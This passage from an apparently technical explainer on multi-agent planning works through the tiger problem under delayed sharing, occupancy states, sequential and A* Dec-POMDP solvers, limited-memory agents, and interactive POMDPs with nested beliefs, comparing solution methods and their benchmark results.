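The two-agent tiger problem can illustrate a case between full sharing and none, in which each agent learns one step late what its partner heard. Suppose both agents listen twice and then make a final decision. When they decide, the first pair of growls is common information, but each agent's second growl is still private.

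If both first growls came from the left, the coordinator believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. The best prescription is then for each agent to open the right door regardless of its second growl, which gives an average reward of 17.9. If each agent instead opened the door only when its second growl also came from the left, the average would be 15.3. If the first growls disagree, the best prescription is for both agents to listen again, which gives a reward of −2.

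An agent that hears its second growl from the right is only 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. If it were acting alone, it should leave both doors shut, but here it should open the right door, because its partner is certain to open the same one and the team's rewards are better when both agents open it together.

The first growls agree with probability 0.745, so the total is

$$-4 + 0.745 \times 17.9 - 0.255 \times 2 \approx 8.8.$$

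With no sharing the optimum is 5.19, and with immediate sharing it is 13.02. Delayed sharing closes a little under half of the gap.

The coordinator also makes the final decision easier to compute. An agent's complete rule for the last step has to cover eight cases, because there are four possible pairs of first growls and two possible second growls for each pair. Each agent therefore has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible rules, which makes about 43 million pairs of rules. For a given pair of first growls, however, each agent has only nine possible prescriptions, which makes 81 pairs of prescriptions. The coordinator needs to compare only $4 \times 81 = 324$ pairs of prescriptions in all.

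### What if the agents have no common observations?

In the standard tiger problem, neither agent learns what the other has heard or done, so the coordinator observes nothing while they act. It knows the model and the rules it has prescribed, so it can still calculate the occupancy state, which is the joint probability distribution over the state of the world and all the agents' histories. Researchers usually call the prescriptions decision rules in this case, since an agent's private information is its entire history.

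After both agents have listened once, the tiger is in one of two places and each agent has heard one of two growls. The occupancy state therefore has eight entries:

| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| Left | Right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Right | Left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Right | Right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

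The top left entry is $0.5 \times 0.85 \times 0.85$. An agent can recover its belief from the table by keeping only the rows that match what it heard. If agent 1 heard a growl from the left, the two matching rows add up to 0.5, and the tiger is on the left with probability $(0.36125 + 0.06375)/0.5 = 0.85$. Its partner heard the same thing with probability $(0.36125 + 0.01125)/0.5 = 0.745$.

A separate list of probabilities for each agent would omit the correlation between what the agents hear, which the planner needs to judge how often they will open the same door. Each agent hears a growl from the left with probability 0.5. If their observations were independent, both would hear one with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.3725 because both are listening to the same tiger.

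Let $\xi_t(s,h)$ be the probability of state $s$ and joint history $h$ at step $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the decision rules that give the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \delta_t(h)$. The next occupancy state is

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s', (h, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o})\big) = O(s', \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o}) \sum_s T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')\, \xi_t(s, h).$$

This is the single agent's belief update without the final division. A single agent divides because it has received one particular observation and can rule out the others. The planner receives no observation, so it keeps all the possibilities and their probabilities. The update is therefore deterministic given the current occupancy state and the chosen decision rules. Growls are still random for the agents, but the planner only has to find the best sequence of decision rules.

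Once the planner fixes the rules for all the remaining steps, the expected reward is a linear function of the occupancy state $\xi$. The optimal value is the highest of finitely many such functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex, like the optimal value of a belief in a POMDP. Dibangoye and colleagues used this property in 2016 to adapt POMDP solvers to Dec-POMDPs.

### Where did the difficulty go?

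The reduction to one planner is exact, so it cannot make a NEXP-complete problem easy. The tiger problem has two states, but its occupancy state has $2 \times 4^t$ entries after $t$ rounds of listening, which is more than two million after ten rounds. The planner's options grow even faster, because it chooses a decision rule for each agent instead of an action. After two rounds, each agent has four possible histories and 81 possible rules, which makes 6,561 pairs. After four rounds, the planner has about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ pairs to choose from at a single step.

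Garrido-Merchán counts about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of prescriptions for three agents with eight possible private observations and four actions each. He concludes that the method is practical mainly when the agents have little private information because they observe most things in common. He also notes that no efficient translation can turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of similar size unless PSPACE equals NEXP, which few complexity theorists expect.

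Some problems can still be much smaller than they look. As long as both agents in the tiger problem only listen, the order of the growls does not matter. An agent that has heard ten growls could have any of 1,024 histories, but only the number of growls from the left matters, so these histories fall into 11 groups. The occupancy state then needs 242 entries instead of about two million. Solvers search for such groups automatically, merging histories that give an agent the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' histories.

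### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

A planner can choose the agents' rules one at a time even when the agents act simultaneously. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024), the planner chooses a rule for agent 1, then for agent 2, and so on, before moving to the next time step. This doesn't restrict the team, because the best pair of rules is also the best choice for agent 1 followed by the best choice for agent 2.

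It is important not to confuse this with improving the agents' policies in turn. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, give a small game in which two agents each choose between two actions, here called A and B, and receive a shared reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 2 | −10 |
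| **Agent 1 plays B** | −10 | 6 |

If both agents play A, neither can do better by changing alone, since that would lower the reward from 2 to −10. Control theorists call such a joint policy person-by-person optimal, which is the same as a Nash equilibrium in a game with a shared reward. Agents that take turns choosing a best response to each other can miss the team's optimum of 6, as happened in the search by Nair and colleagues. An agent prefers A whenever its partner plays A with a probability above 4/7, so two agents that each start by playing A with probability 0.9 get stuck at a reward of 2.

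A planner that chooses in sequence avoids this. For each of agent 1's options, it calculates what the team would earn if agent 2 then chose as well as possible. Option A leads to 2 and option B to 6, so it picks B.

Choosing in sequence also makes each update much cheaper. When the planner chooses both rules together, the best action after one of agent 1's histories depends on what agent 2 does after each of its own histories. In the worst case, the planner has to try every pair of rules. Now suppose that it evaluates agent 1's options against one fixed continuation, which already specifies agent 2's rule and everything that follows. It can then choose the action after each of agent 1's histories separately:

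$$\delta_1(h_1) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s,\,h_2} \xi(s, h_1, h_2)\, \beta(s, h_1, h_2, a),$$

where $\beta$ is the expected reward from this point on if agent 1 takes action $a$. After four rounds of listening, agent 1 has 16 histories and three actions, so the planner compares 48 numbers for each continuation instead of $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ pairs of rules. It repeats this for every continuation it has stored and keeps the best result.

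Peralez and colleagues show that the complexity of an update falls from doubly exponential to polynomial. However, the polynomial is in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored continuations, and the occupancy state still grows exponentially with time. The planner also makes more decisions, because a problem with $n$ agents and $h$ steps becomes one with $nh$ steps.

### How well does it work?

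Peralez and colleagues built this idea into a learning algorithm that stores one linear value function for each step. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes explores other rules and sometimes accepts a worse policy. They compared it with a version that chooses all the rules together and with two methods where each agent learns on its own. Each run had one hour on one processor core, and the table gives the best of three runs over 100 steps.

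| Problem | Rules chosen in sequence | Rules chosen together | Independent Q-learning | Advantage actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 169.30 | −165.42 | −184.71 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.72 | 308.40 |
| Box pushing | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | 560.16 | 599.97 |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | Out of time | 124.73 | 152.52 |

In the tiger problem, two agents that never open a door get a total reward of -200 over 100 steps, and the independent learners did only slightly better. The learners did nearly as well as the planners in the recycling problem, where two robots collect cans and only occasionally need each other's help. Central planning makes the biggest difference when the reward depends on the agents taking the right actions at the same time.

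The sequential method has a larger advantage with more agents. With five agents in the tiger problem, the version that chooses all the rules together ran out of time at four steps. The sequential version handled ten steps and scored 2.41, while the independent learners scored −127 and −132.

These results are not always optimal, despite the paper's title. With five agents, the method earned −0.16 over six steps and −5.43 over eight. The agents could have earned −4.16 over eight steps by following the six-step policy and then listening twice. The algorithm is guaranteed to get as close to the optimum as desired if it runs long enough, but one hour was evidently too short for the eight-step problem.

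### Searching with multi-agent A*

A* is a standard search method in artificial intelligence. It keeps a list of unfinished solutions, each with an estimate of the best result it could lead to, and always extends the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates are never too low, the first finished solution to reach the top of the list is optimal, because no unfinished one can beat it.

In multi-agent A*, an unfinished solution is a joint policy that specifies actions for only some of the agents' histories. The version Koops and colleagues use assigns an action to one group of histories at a time. Each extension in the tiger problem therefore has only three options, but completing a policy takes many more extensions.

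The planner can get estimates that are never too low by pretending that the agents will know more than they will. The crudest estimate comes from assuming that they see the exact state at every remaining step. Revealing the state only periodically, as Koops and colleagues do, splits a long problem into short ones that are easier to solve. In a tighter version, the agents must choose one more joint action before they can use the revealed state.

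For box pushing over 100 steps, this gives an upper bound of 2,453.4. The search found a policy worth 2,433.5, which is within 1% of the optimum and better than the 2,366.21 from sequential planning. For the Mars rovers, sequential planning did better, reaching 255.18 against a bound of 265.7. The search found 234.1, or about 244 when it grouped histories more aggressively.

The optimal value is less certain for the tiger problem. The search found a policy worth 170.9 over 100 steps, almost exactly what Peralez and colleagues found. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that 170.9 is close to optimal, because the best upper bound that Koops and colleagues list is 206.4. Over 20 steps, an earlier solver by Dibangoye and colleagues reached 28.75, the A* search 29.12 and sequential planning 30.37. Sinha and colleagues have since reached 31.58 with agents that have only three memory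 states each.

### What does limited memory cost?

An optimal policy may require an agent to remember its entire history. Sinha and colleagues study agents that can't, because each has a fixed number of memory states. At every step, an agent's policy uses its current memory state and latest observation to choose an action and the next memory state. The policy may change from step to step, so the agent can still act differently early and late. An agent with one memory state can react only to its latest observation.

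| Memory states per agent | Tiger, 100 steps | Box pushing, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −123.01 | 2,228.57 |
| 2 | 120.30 | 2,352.18 |
| 3 | 145.14 | 2,410.70 |
| 4 | 152.04 | 2,421.33 |

Memory is essential in the tiger problem, where a single growl is too little evidence to act on. In box pushing, agents with one memory state earn 92% of the best known value. In the Mars rovers problem, they earn 252.63, more than the A* search achieved. Both problems have far more states than the tiger problem, so a problem's size is a poor guide to how much memory its agents need.

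The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it improves one agent's rule at a time and may stop at a joint policy that is only locally optimal. Some of the shortfall in the tiger problem comes from this search rather than from the lack of memory. Over 50 steps, agents with four memory states earned 69.71, less than the 71.64 they earned with three. An agent can always leave its fourth memory state unused, so the search must have missed a four-state policy that earns at least 71.64.

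Sinha and colleagues use two techniques to avoid bad stopping points. One is to make the agents temporarily risk-seeking. Instead of the average reward $\mathbb{E}[X]$, an agent maximizes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to high rewards when $\lambda$ is positive. In the game with rewards of 2 and 6, suppose that the partner plays A with probability 0.9. The average reward is 0.8 for A and −8.4 for B, so an ordinary agent chooses A. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are about 1.9 for A and 3.7 for B, so a risk-seeking agent chooses B. Its partner then does best to choose B too, and the team earns 6. The algorithm gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so that the final policy maximizes the ordinary average.

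The other technique is to change policies slowly. After each update, an agent follows a mixture of its old and new policies, which keeps actions and situations from disappearing before the search has explored them.

In the tiger problem with two memory states and 100 steps, the algorithm earned 120.30 with both techniques and 91.93 with slow changes alone. With neither, it earned −200, which is what the agents get if they listen at every step. This is probably because an agent gains nothing by storing a growl if its later rules ignore the memory, and gains nothing by changing those rules if the memory contains nothing useful. To do better, the agent has to change at least two of its rules together. A single agent with limited memory can therefore have the same coordination problem with its later self that two agents have with each other.

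### What does the reduction assume?

All of these methods assume that every agent's policy is settled before the agents start to act, either by a central planner or by the agents each running the same calculation. If the agents each run the calculation, they also need a common way to break ties. For example, when two devices share a channel, "device 1 goes first" and "device 2 goes first" may be equally good plans, but the messages collide if each device picks the plan in which it goes first.

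The agents must also share the same model and the same prior, or starting probabilities. Otherwise they would calculate different values of $\Pi$ from the same common information and look up different prescriptions. The planner also needs to know the transition and observation functions to update the occupancy state.

Finally, the agents must share one reward. A device with its own goals might transmit when its prescription was to stay silent, or stay silent when it had a packet to send. Its partner would then draw the wrong conclusion about the device's buffer. With a common reward, no agent can gain by departing from an optimal joint policy. Assistance games also meet this condition, since the human and the machine share a reward that only the human knows.

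Splitting information into common and private parts is still useful when two players have exactly opposite interests, but one coordinator can no longer choose for both. Garrido-Merchán describes how poker programs such as ReBeL use a public belief state, which combines the public record of the game with a probability distribution over each player's private cards. In a three-card version of poker, suppose the first player always checks with a jack or a queen, and checks with a king two times out of three. After a check, an observer who sees no cards should assign probabilities of 0.375 to the jack, 0.375 to the queen and 0.25 to the king. This calculation is valid only if the observer knows the player's policy. A team's planner knows the policies because it chose them, but opponents have to get that knowledge from somewhere else, such as an equilibrium that each expects the other to follow.

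## How does an agent plan with beliefs about another agent's beliefs?

When each agent acts for itself, an agent is not told the others' policies and may not know what they have seen or what they want. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the I-POMDP for this situation. The agent forms beliefs about the other agents as well as the world, updates them by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

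### Putting the other agent into the state

The model takes the viewpoint of one agent, called $i$, that shares its surroundings with another agent, $j$. An interactive state combines a state of the physical world with a model of $j$. If $M_j$ is the set of models that $i$ considers possible, the set of interactive states is

$$IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

and the full I-POMDP is the tuple $\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i \rangle$, where $A$ now contains joint actions. With more agents, an interactive state includes a model of each.

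A model of $j$ must contain enough to predict $j$'s next action. The simpler kind, a subintentional model, leaves out $j$'s goals and beliefs. It might give each of $j$'s actions the same probability, give them fixed probabilities that $i$ can estimate, or represent $j$ as a small machine that moves between a few internal states.

An intentional model treats $j$ as a rational planner. It consists of $j$'s type, which is everything private to $j$ that affects its decisions:

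$$\theta_j = \langle b_j, A_j, \Omega_j, T_j, O_j, R_j, OC_j \rangle.$$

Here $b_j$ is $j$'s belief and $OC_j$ is its optimality criterion, such as a horizon or a discount factor. The frame is the type without the belief. In the tiger problem, $j$'s frame includes how well it hears and how much it loses by meeting the tiger, while its belief is about where the tiger is. The frame stays the same while the belief changes with every observation. The word "type" comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in the 1960s to analyse games whose players do not know each other's payoffs.

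Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add two assumptions about the agents' autonomy. The first is that no agent can observe another's model directly, so $i$ has to infer what $j$ believes and wants. The second is that no agent's actions can change another's model directly, so if $i$ wants $j$ to believe something, it has to change the world in a way that $j$ will notice.

### The belief update

Suppose that $i$ has just acted and received the observation $o_i$. Its new belief that the world is in state $s'$ and that $j$ has type $\theta_j'$ is

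$$b_i'(s',\theta_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, T_i(s,\mathbf{a},s')\, O_i(s',\mathbf{a},o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',\mathbf{a},o_j)\, \tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j').$$

The outer sum covers only the earlier types $\theta_j$ that have the same frame as $\theta_j'$. The calculation is easiest to follow in this order:

1. **Predict $j$'s action.** For each type that $j$ might have, $i$ solves $j$'s planning problem. The term $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ is divided equally among $j$'s optimal actions and is zero for all the others.
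2. **Predict the world.** The transition function $T_i$ gives the probability of each new state after the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
3. **Simulate what $j$ observes.** Agent $i$ can't see $j$'s observation, so it considers every possible one, with probabilities from $O_j$.
4. **Update $j$'s belief.** For each of these observations, $i$ works out what $j$ would now believe. The term $\tau$ is 1 if $j$'s belief would change from $b_j$ to $b_j'$, and 0 otherwise.
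5. **Weight by $i$'s own observation.** The term $O_i$ gives more weight to the combinations that make $o_i$ likely, and the constant $\beta$ makes the new belief add up to one.

The second and fifth steps are the ordinary POMDP update. The other three are new, and the first takes the most computation, because $i$ has to solve $j$'s planning problem to update its own belief. If $i$ has a subintentional model of $j$, it can read the action probabilities directly from it and then add the new observation to $j$'s history.

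Choosing an action works as it does in a POMDP, except that $i$ also averages over what $j$ might do:

$$U(b_i) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} \Pr(o_i \mid a_i,b_i)\, U(b_i') \Big].$$

### Building the beliefs from the bottom up

If $j$ is also an agent of this kind, its belief includes a model of $i$, which includes a belief about $j$, and so on. An agent cannot in general compute with an endless chain of beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a version that stops at a chosen nesting level and build it starting from the lowest level.

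A level-0 agent has a belief about the physical world only. It treats the other agent's actions as noise in the transition and observation functions, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has a belief about the world and about level-0 models of the other. A level-2 agent has a belief about the world and about models up to level 1, and so on upwards. In the tiger problem, the beliefs might be:

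| Level | What agent $i$ might believe |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tiger is probably on the left. |
| 1 | The tiger is probably on the left, and $j$ probably thinks so too. |
| 2 | The tiger is probably on the left, and $j$ probably thinks that I am still unsure. |

The agent solves the lowest level first. The resulting policies give it the action probabilities it needs at the next level, which it can then solve like a POMDP. A level-$l$ agent always models others as less sophisticated than itself, so it may fail to predict an agent that reasons at its own level or above.

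### The tiger game with creaking doors

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version of the two-agent tiger problem differs from the team version of Nair and colleagues in three ways.

Each agent has its own reward, which uses the same numbers as in the single-agent problem and doesn't depend on what the other agent does in the same step. In the team version, an agent has to predict which door its partner will open. Here, it matters only whether the other agent has opened a door, because the tiger then moves to a random door and earlier growls become useless.

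An agent that listens also hears whether a door creaks. If the other agent opens the left door, the listener hears a creak from the left with probability 0.9, a creak from the right with probability 0.05 and silence with probability 0.05. If the other agent also listens, there is silence with probability 0.9 and a false creak from each side with probability 0.05.

Finally, a growl is still informative when the other agent has just opened a door. It comes from the tiger's new side with probability 0.85, whereas in the team version it comes from a random side.

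Suppose $i$ is a level-1 agent. Neither agent knows where the tiger is, and $i$ knows that $j$ assigns a probability of 0.5 to each door. Agent $i$ listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

Agent $i$ first solves $j$'s problem for a belief of 0.5 and finds that $j$ will certainly listen, so the tiger stays where it is. Agent $j$ will then have heard one growl, so it will believe the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 or 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, $j$ hears the correct side with probability 0.85, so the combination "tiger on the left, $j$ at 0.85" has probability $0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$. Agent $i$ then multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of its own observation, which is $0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.765$ if the tiger is on the left and $0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.135$ if it is on the right.

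| Tiger | $j$'s probability for "left" | Predicted | Weight | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

The top two rows add up to 0.85, which is what a lone agent would believe after one growl. The first and third rows show that $i$ is 74.5% sure that $j$ also leans towards the left. The silence doesn't change $i$'s beliefs, because $i$ was already certain that $j$ would listen.

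If the same thing happens again, $i$ becomes 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. But $j$ is a level-0 agent, which treats the other agent as noise, so it thinks $i$ may have opened a door in the meantime. If $j$ assigns a 0.1 chance to each door having been opened, two growls from the left raise its probability that the tiger is on the left only to 0.95. Two conflicting growls leave that probability at 0.38 if the last came from the right, or 0.62 if it came from the left. Agent $i$ knows that it opened neither door, so it can track $j$'s mistake as well as $j$'s evidence.

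### Is this better than treating the other agent as noise?

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the I-POMDP with their noise model, in which $j$ opens each door with probability 0.1. They derive this number from $j$'s own decision problem. With one step left, $j$ opens a door only if it assigns one side a probability above 0.9. If $i$ knows nothing about $j$'s belief and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, $i$ expects $j$ to open each door with probability 0.1.

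With one step left, the two approaches have the same value because $j$'s actions can no longer affect $i$. With two steps left, the I-POMDP has a higher value because $i$ knows that $j$ behaves differently when it has another step to come. With three steps left, the gap widens because $i$ can also track how $j$'s belief changes. After hearing one growl from the left and no creak, $i$ predicts that $j$ will listen next with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025 and open the left door with probability 0.009. Under the noise model, these probabilities are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

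Better predictions also change how $i$ should interpret a creak. Suppose $i$ listens at this point and hears a creak from the left. Under the noise model, there is a 70% chance that $j$ opened a door, so $i$ should largely disregard the earlier growls. Under the I-POMDP, the chance is only 16%, so the creak is probably a false alarm.

Each value function gives the reward that an agent expects if its own model of $j$ is right, so comparing them doesn't quite measure how much better the I-POMDP agent performs. The agent with the noise model expects less partly because it expects the tiger to move more often. If $j$ really is the rational level-0 agent that $i$ imagines, $i$'s policy is at least as good as any other, but otherwise the comparison doesn't show which approach would earn more.

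### What carries over, and what does it cost?

Several useful properties of POMDPs still hold. Agent $i$'s interactive belief is still a sufficient statistic for its history, so the agent can discard the history. With finite nesting, the optimal values again form a convex surface made of flat pieces. Value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly over longer horizons, still converges to a unique value function, and each iteration multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

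The beliefs themselves are much harder to store. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number. A level-1 belief consists of two curves, one for each position of the tiger, that show how likely each of $j$'s possible level-0 beliefs is. A level-2 belief is a distribution over pairs of such curves, and since a curve can have any shape, no fixed list of parameters can describe every curve. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, show that beliefs at level 2 and above cannot, in general, assign a probability to every possible lower-level belief. In practice, an agent has to consider only a limited set of models.

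Even then, an agent that considers at most $M$ models at each level must solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs to solve a level-$l$ I-POMDP. With ten models per level, that is about a thousand POMDPs at level 3. Solving an I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard for finite horizons and undecidable for infinite ones, as is solving a single-agent POMDP.

A Dec-POMDP planner has to find the best combination of policies, which is NEXP-complete. An I-POMDP agent takes its models of the other agent as given and only has to find a best response, so its apparently lower complexity is for a different problem.

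The number of models also grows over time. In the creaking-door game, $j$ can receive six observations after listening, so one model of $j$ can turn into six after one step and 216 after three. $i$ has three actions and six observations of its own, so it may have to plan for 18 different beliefs after one step, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four.

### Sampling the other agent's possible beliefs

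Most of the basic solution methods date from between 2005 and 2012, and their running times were measured on computers of that period, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the times themselves.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter, published in full in 2009, replaces the exact belief with a random sample of interactive states, called particles. In the tiger game, one particle might be "tiger on the left, $j$ at 0.5". The filter solves $j$'s problem for each particle and simulates the next state of the world. It then splits the particle into one copy for each thing $j$ might observe, and weights the copies by the probabilities of $j$'s and $i$'s observations. Finally, it draws a new sample of the original size in proportion to the weights. At level 2, $j$'s belief inside each particle is itself a set of particles, and the filter calls itself to update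 them.

With 1,000 particles, the particle filter took 0.33 seconds for a level-1 update in the tiger game, compared with 85 seconds for a method that divides the space of beliefs into a regular grid. At level 2, the filter took 12 minutes and the grid method took 77 minutes. Adding a level still greatly increases the filter's running time, because each of the 1,000 particles then contains 1,000 more, for a total of a million.

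Sampling beliefs doesn't stop the number of possible futures from growing with each step planned. Planning two steps ahead from a level-1 belief took 1.4 seconds, planning four took 19 minutes, and the planner ran out of memory at five. When Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sampled $i$'s future observations instead of considering all of them, they could plan seven steps ahead in 12 minutes.

### Grouping models that behave the same way

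Agent $i$ cares about $j$'s beliefs only because they affect what $j$ does. Two models of $j$ are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policy, so $i$ can treat them as one. For example, if $j$ has one step left, it will listen whether it assigns a probability of 0.3 or 0.6 to the tiger being on the left. The infinitely many beliefs that $j$ could have at this step fall into three groups: below 0.1, above 0.9 and everything in between.

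Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, prove that $i$ loses nothing by keeping one model from each group and giving it the group's total probability. (An interactive dynamic influence diagram is an I-POMDP drawn as a network of variables, which can make it quicker to solve.)

To find out which models are equivalent, however, $i$ would normally have to solve them all first. Doshi, Zeng and Chen, in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, had avoided some of this work by assuming that similar beliefs probably lead to similar behaviour. Their method clusters the models and keeps a fixed number of representatives, but it still generates every new model at each step before discarding most of them. Zeng and Doshi combine $j$'s possible policies into a single graph and use it to check in advance whether an updated model would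 behave differently from the existing ones. They create the model only if it would. They also solve only some of the initial models and assign the rest to the nearest solved one. Their method was about ten times as fast as clustering, with a similar loss of reward.

They go further by grouping models that lead to the same action at the current step. There are then at most as many groups as $j$ has actions. This usually makes the solution approximate, because models in the same group may lead to different actions after the next observation.

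### Improving small controllers

Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, represent each agent's policy as a controller with a small number of nodes. Each node specifies an action and which node to move to after each observation. Agent $i$ then only has to track which node agent $j$ is in, rather than $j$'s belief, which reduces $i$'s infinite set of models of $j$ to a small finite set. The algorithm repeatedly improves $j$'s controller a little and then improves $i$'s controller in response, adding nodes only when it can't improve the controllers any further.

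The table compares it with the best earlier method, which plans for a selected set of beliefs. In the machine maintenance problem, two agents operate, inspect and repair the same machine.

| Problem | Level | Reward, controllers | Time | Reward, earlier method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 11.34 | 69 s | 5.34 | 2,000 s |
| Tiger | 2 | 12.48 | 1,109 s | 3.15 | 696 s |
| Tiger | 3 | 13.00 | 3,533 s | – | – |
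| Tiger | 4 | 13.22 | 3,232 s | – | – |
| Maintenance | 1 | 20.22 | 15 s | 4.86 | 815 s |
| Maintenance | 2 | 20.55 | 39 s | 3.27 | 431 s |
| Maintenance | 3 | 21.28 | 117 s | – | – |
| Maintenance | 4 | 21.36 | 157 s | – | – |

In the tiger game, the second level adds 1.14 to the reward, the third 0.52 and the fourth 0.22. Each controller probably played against the opponent it was designed for, which would mean that the opponent also changed from one level to the next. In that case, the figures don't measure how much a deeper reasoner gains against the same opponent, so they don't establish that extra depth is of little use.

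The method also solved two larger problems at level 1. It took a little over two hours on one in which a drone searches a grid for a fugitive (81 physical states), and 23 minutes on one in which investigators look for laundered money (99 states). Level 2 took much longer than the two-hour limit in both. The algorithm can get stuck at a controller that no small change improves, so the quality of its answer is hard to predict.

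### Assuming more, or asking

Some methods reduce computation by simplifying $i$'s model of $j$. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that $j$ can see the full state of the world. Agent $i$ can then work out $j$'s strategy in advance as a function of the state, and needs a belief only about the state. This is reasonable when $j$ is well informed, but it suits the tiger game poorly. Agent $i$ would expect $j$ to go straight to the prize at every step, so it would expect the tiger to keep moving and would see little point in remembering growls.

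Agents that are willing to cooperate can tell each other some of what they would otherwise have to infer, though an opponent has no reason to send honest messages. In *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs*, Chen and Vasal (2020) let neighbours in a network share either their actions, their observations or their beliefs. Each kind of message removes part of the belief update. If agent $j$ reports its action, agent $i$ no longer has to average over what $j$ might have done. If $j$ reports its observation, $i$ no longer has to simulate what $j$ might have seen, and if $j$ reports its belief, $i$ doesn't have to work out how that belief changed.

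*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) also keeps the recursion but changes the planning method. An agent keeps one set of beliefs for itself and another for its partner. It uses the second set to predict the partner's next action, and treats the resulting change in the partner's beliefs as evidence. It then scores its own options by their expected free energy, a measure that favours preferred outcomes and useful information.

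### What if the agent doesn't know the rules?

All of these methods require the agent to know the transition and observation probabilities. *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* (Ng, Boakye and colleagues, 2012) removed this requirement. The agent counts how often each transition and observation has occurred and uses the proportions as estimates. Because it can't see the true state or the other agent's observations, it is unsure of the counts, so it adds them to the interactive state and keeps a belief about them.

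The tests used the creaking-door game, with level-1 agents that planned two steps ahead and initially considered all observations equally likely. An agent did much better with a closer approximation, averaging −15.9 per episode with 4 particles and −1.8 with 16. A learning agent started at a disadvantage against one that already knew the probabilities, but narrowed the gap over 100 episodes. When both agents were learning, each learned less accurately. They earned less than agents that knew the correct probabilities, but more than agents that never revised their wrong ones.

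A learning agent earned considerably less when it wrongly assumed that its well-informed opponent was also still learning than when it modelled the opponent correctly. Ng and colleagues suggest that the agent expected a cautious opponent and therefore spent too much time listening.

### Do the agents' plans fit together?

The I-POMDP and the Dec-POMDP both extend the POMDP to several agents, but they start from different assumptions.

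| | Dec-POMDP | I-POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the policies | Usually one planner, for the whole team | Each agent, for itself |
| Whose reward counts | The team's shared reward | The agent's own reward |
| Starting beliefs | One, which all the agents share | The agent's own, including beliefs about the others |
| Solution | The best joint policy | A best response to the agent's beliefs |

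One objection to the I-POMDP is that two agents can each respond perfectly to what they believe about the other and still do badly together. This can happen to the two devices that share a channel and earn a point only if exactly one of them transmits. If both have a message to send and a level-0 device assumes the other transmits a third of the time, the level-0 device does best to transmit, since it expects to succeed with probability 2/3. A level-1 device predicts this and stays silent. Two level-1 devices therefore both stay silent, and two level-2 devices, each expecting the other to stay silent, both transmit and collide. A planner could avoid both failures by telling one device to go first.

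Experience may not solve the problem. If a level-1 device's belief includes only level-0 models, the device can't learn that the other device is at level 1, however much evidence it sees. If the belief also includes other models, the device can learn, but two identical devices with the same evidence may switch from staying silent to transmitting at the same moment.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi reply that equilibria, the usual alternative, have two weaknesses of their own. One is that a game can have several equilibria. The channel game has one in which device 1 transmits, another in which device 2 does, and a third in which each transmits with probability 0.5. Finding all three doesn't determine what either device should do.

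The other weakness is that an equilibrium policy is a best response only if the others follow the same equilibrium. If a partner is faulty or reasons differently, the policy may be bad. Some refinements of Nash equilibrium specify what to do after a deviation, but they generally assume that everyone behaves as prescribed from then on. An I-POMDP agent can instead assign some probability to the possibility that its partner always opens the left door, raise that probability as evidence accumulates, and adapt. Doshi and colleagues present the ability to exploit such behaviour as a main advantage of the approach.

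The reply is convincing when nobody can coordinate the agents. It is less convincing for a team, because a planner that writes all the policies can pick the best joint policy and break ties for everyone. An I-POMDP agent also does not entirely avoid the selection problem, because it needs a prior over the other agent's models, and two agents with badly matched priors can miscoordinate just as two agents expecting different equilibria can. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open how to choose these priors and when agents that plan this way would reach an equilibrium.

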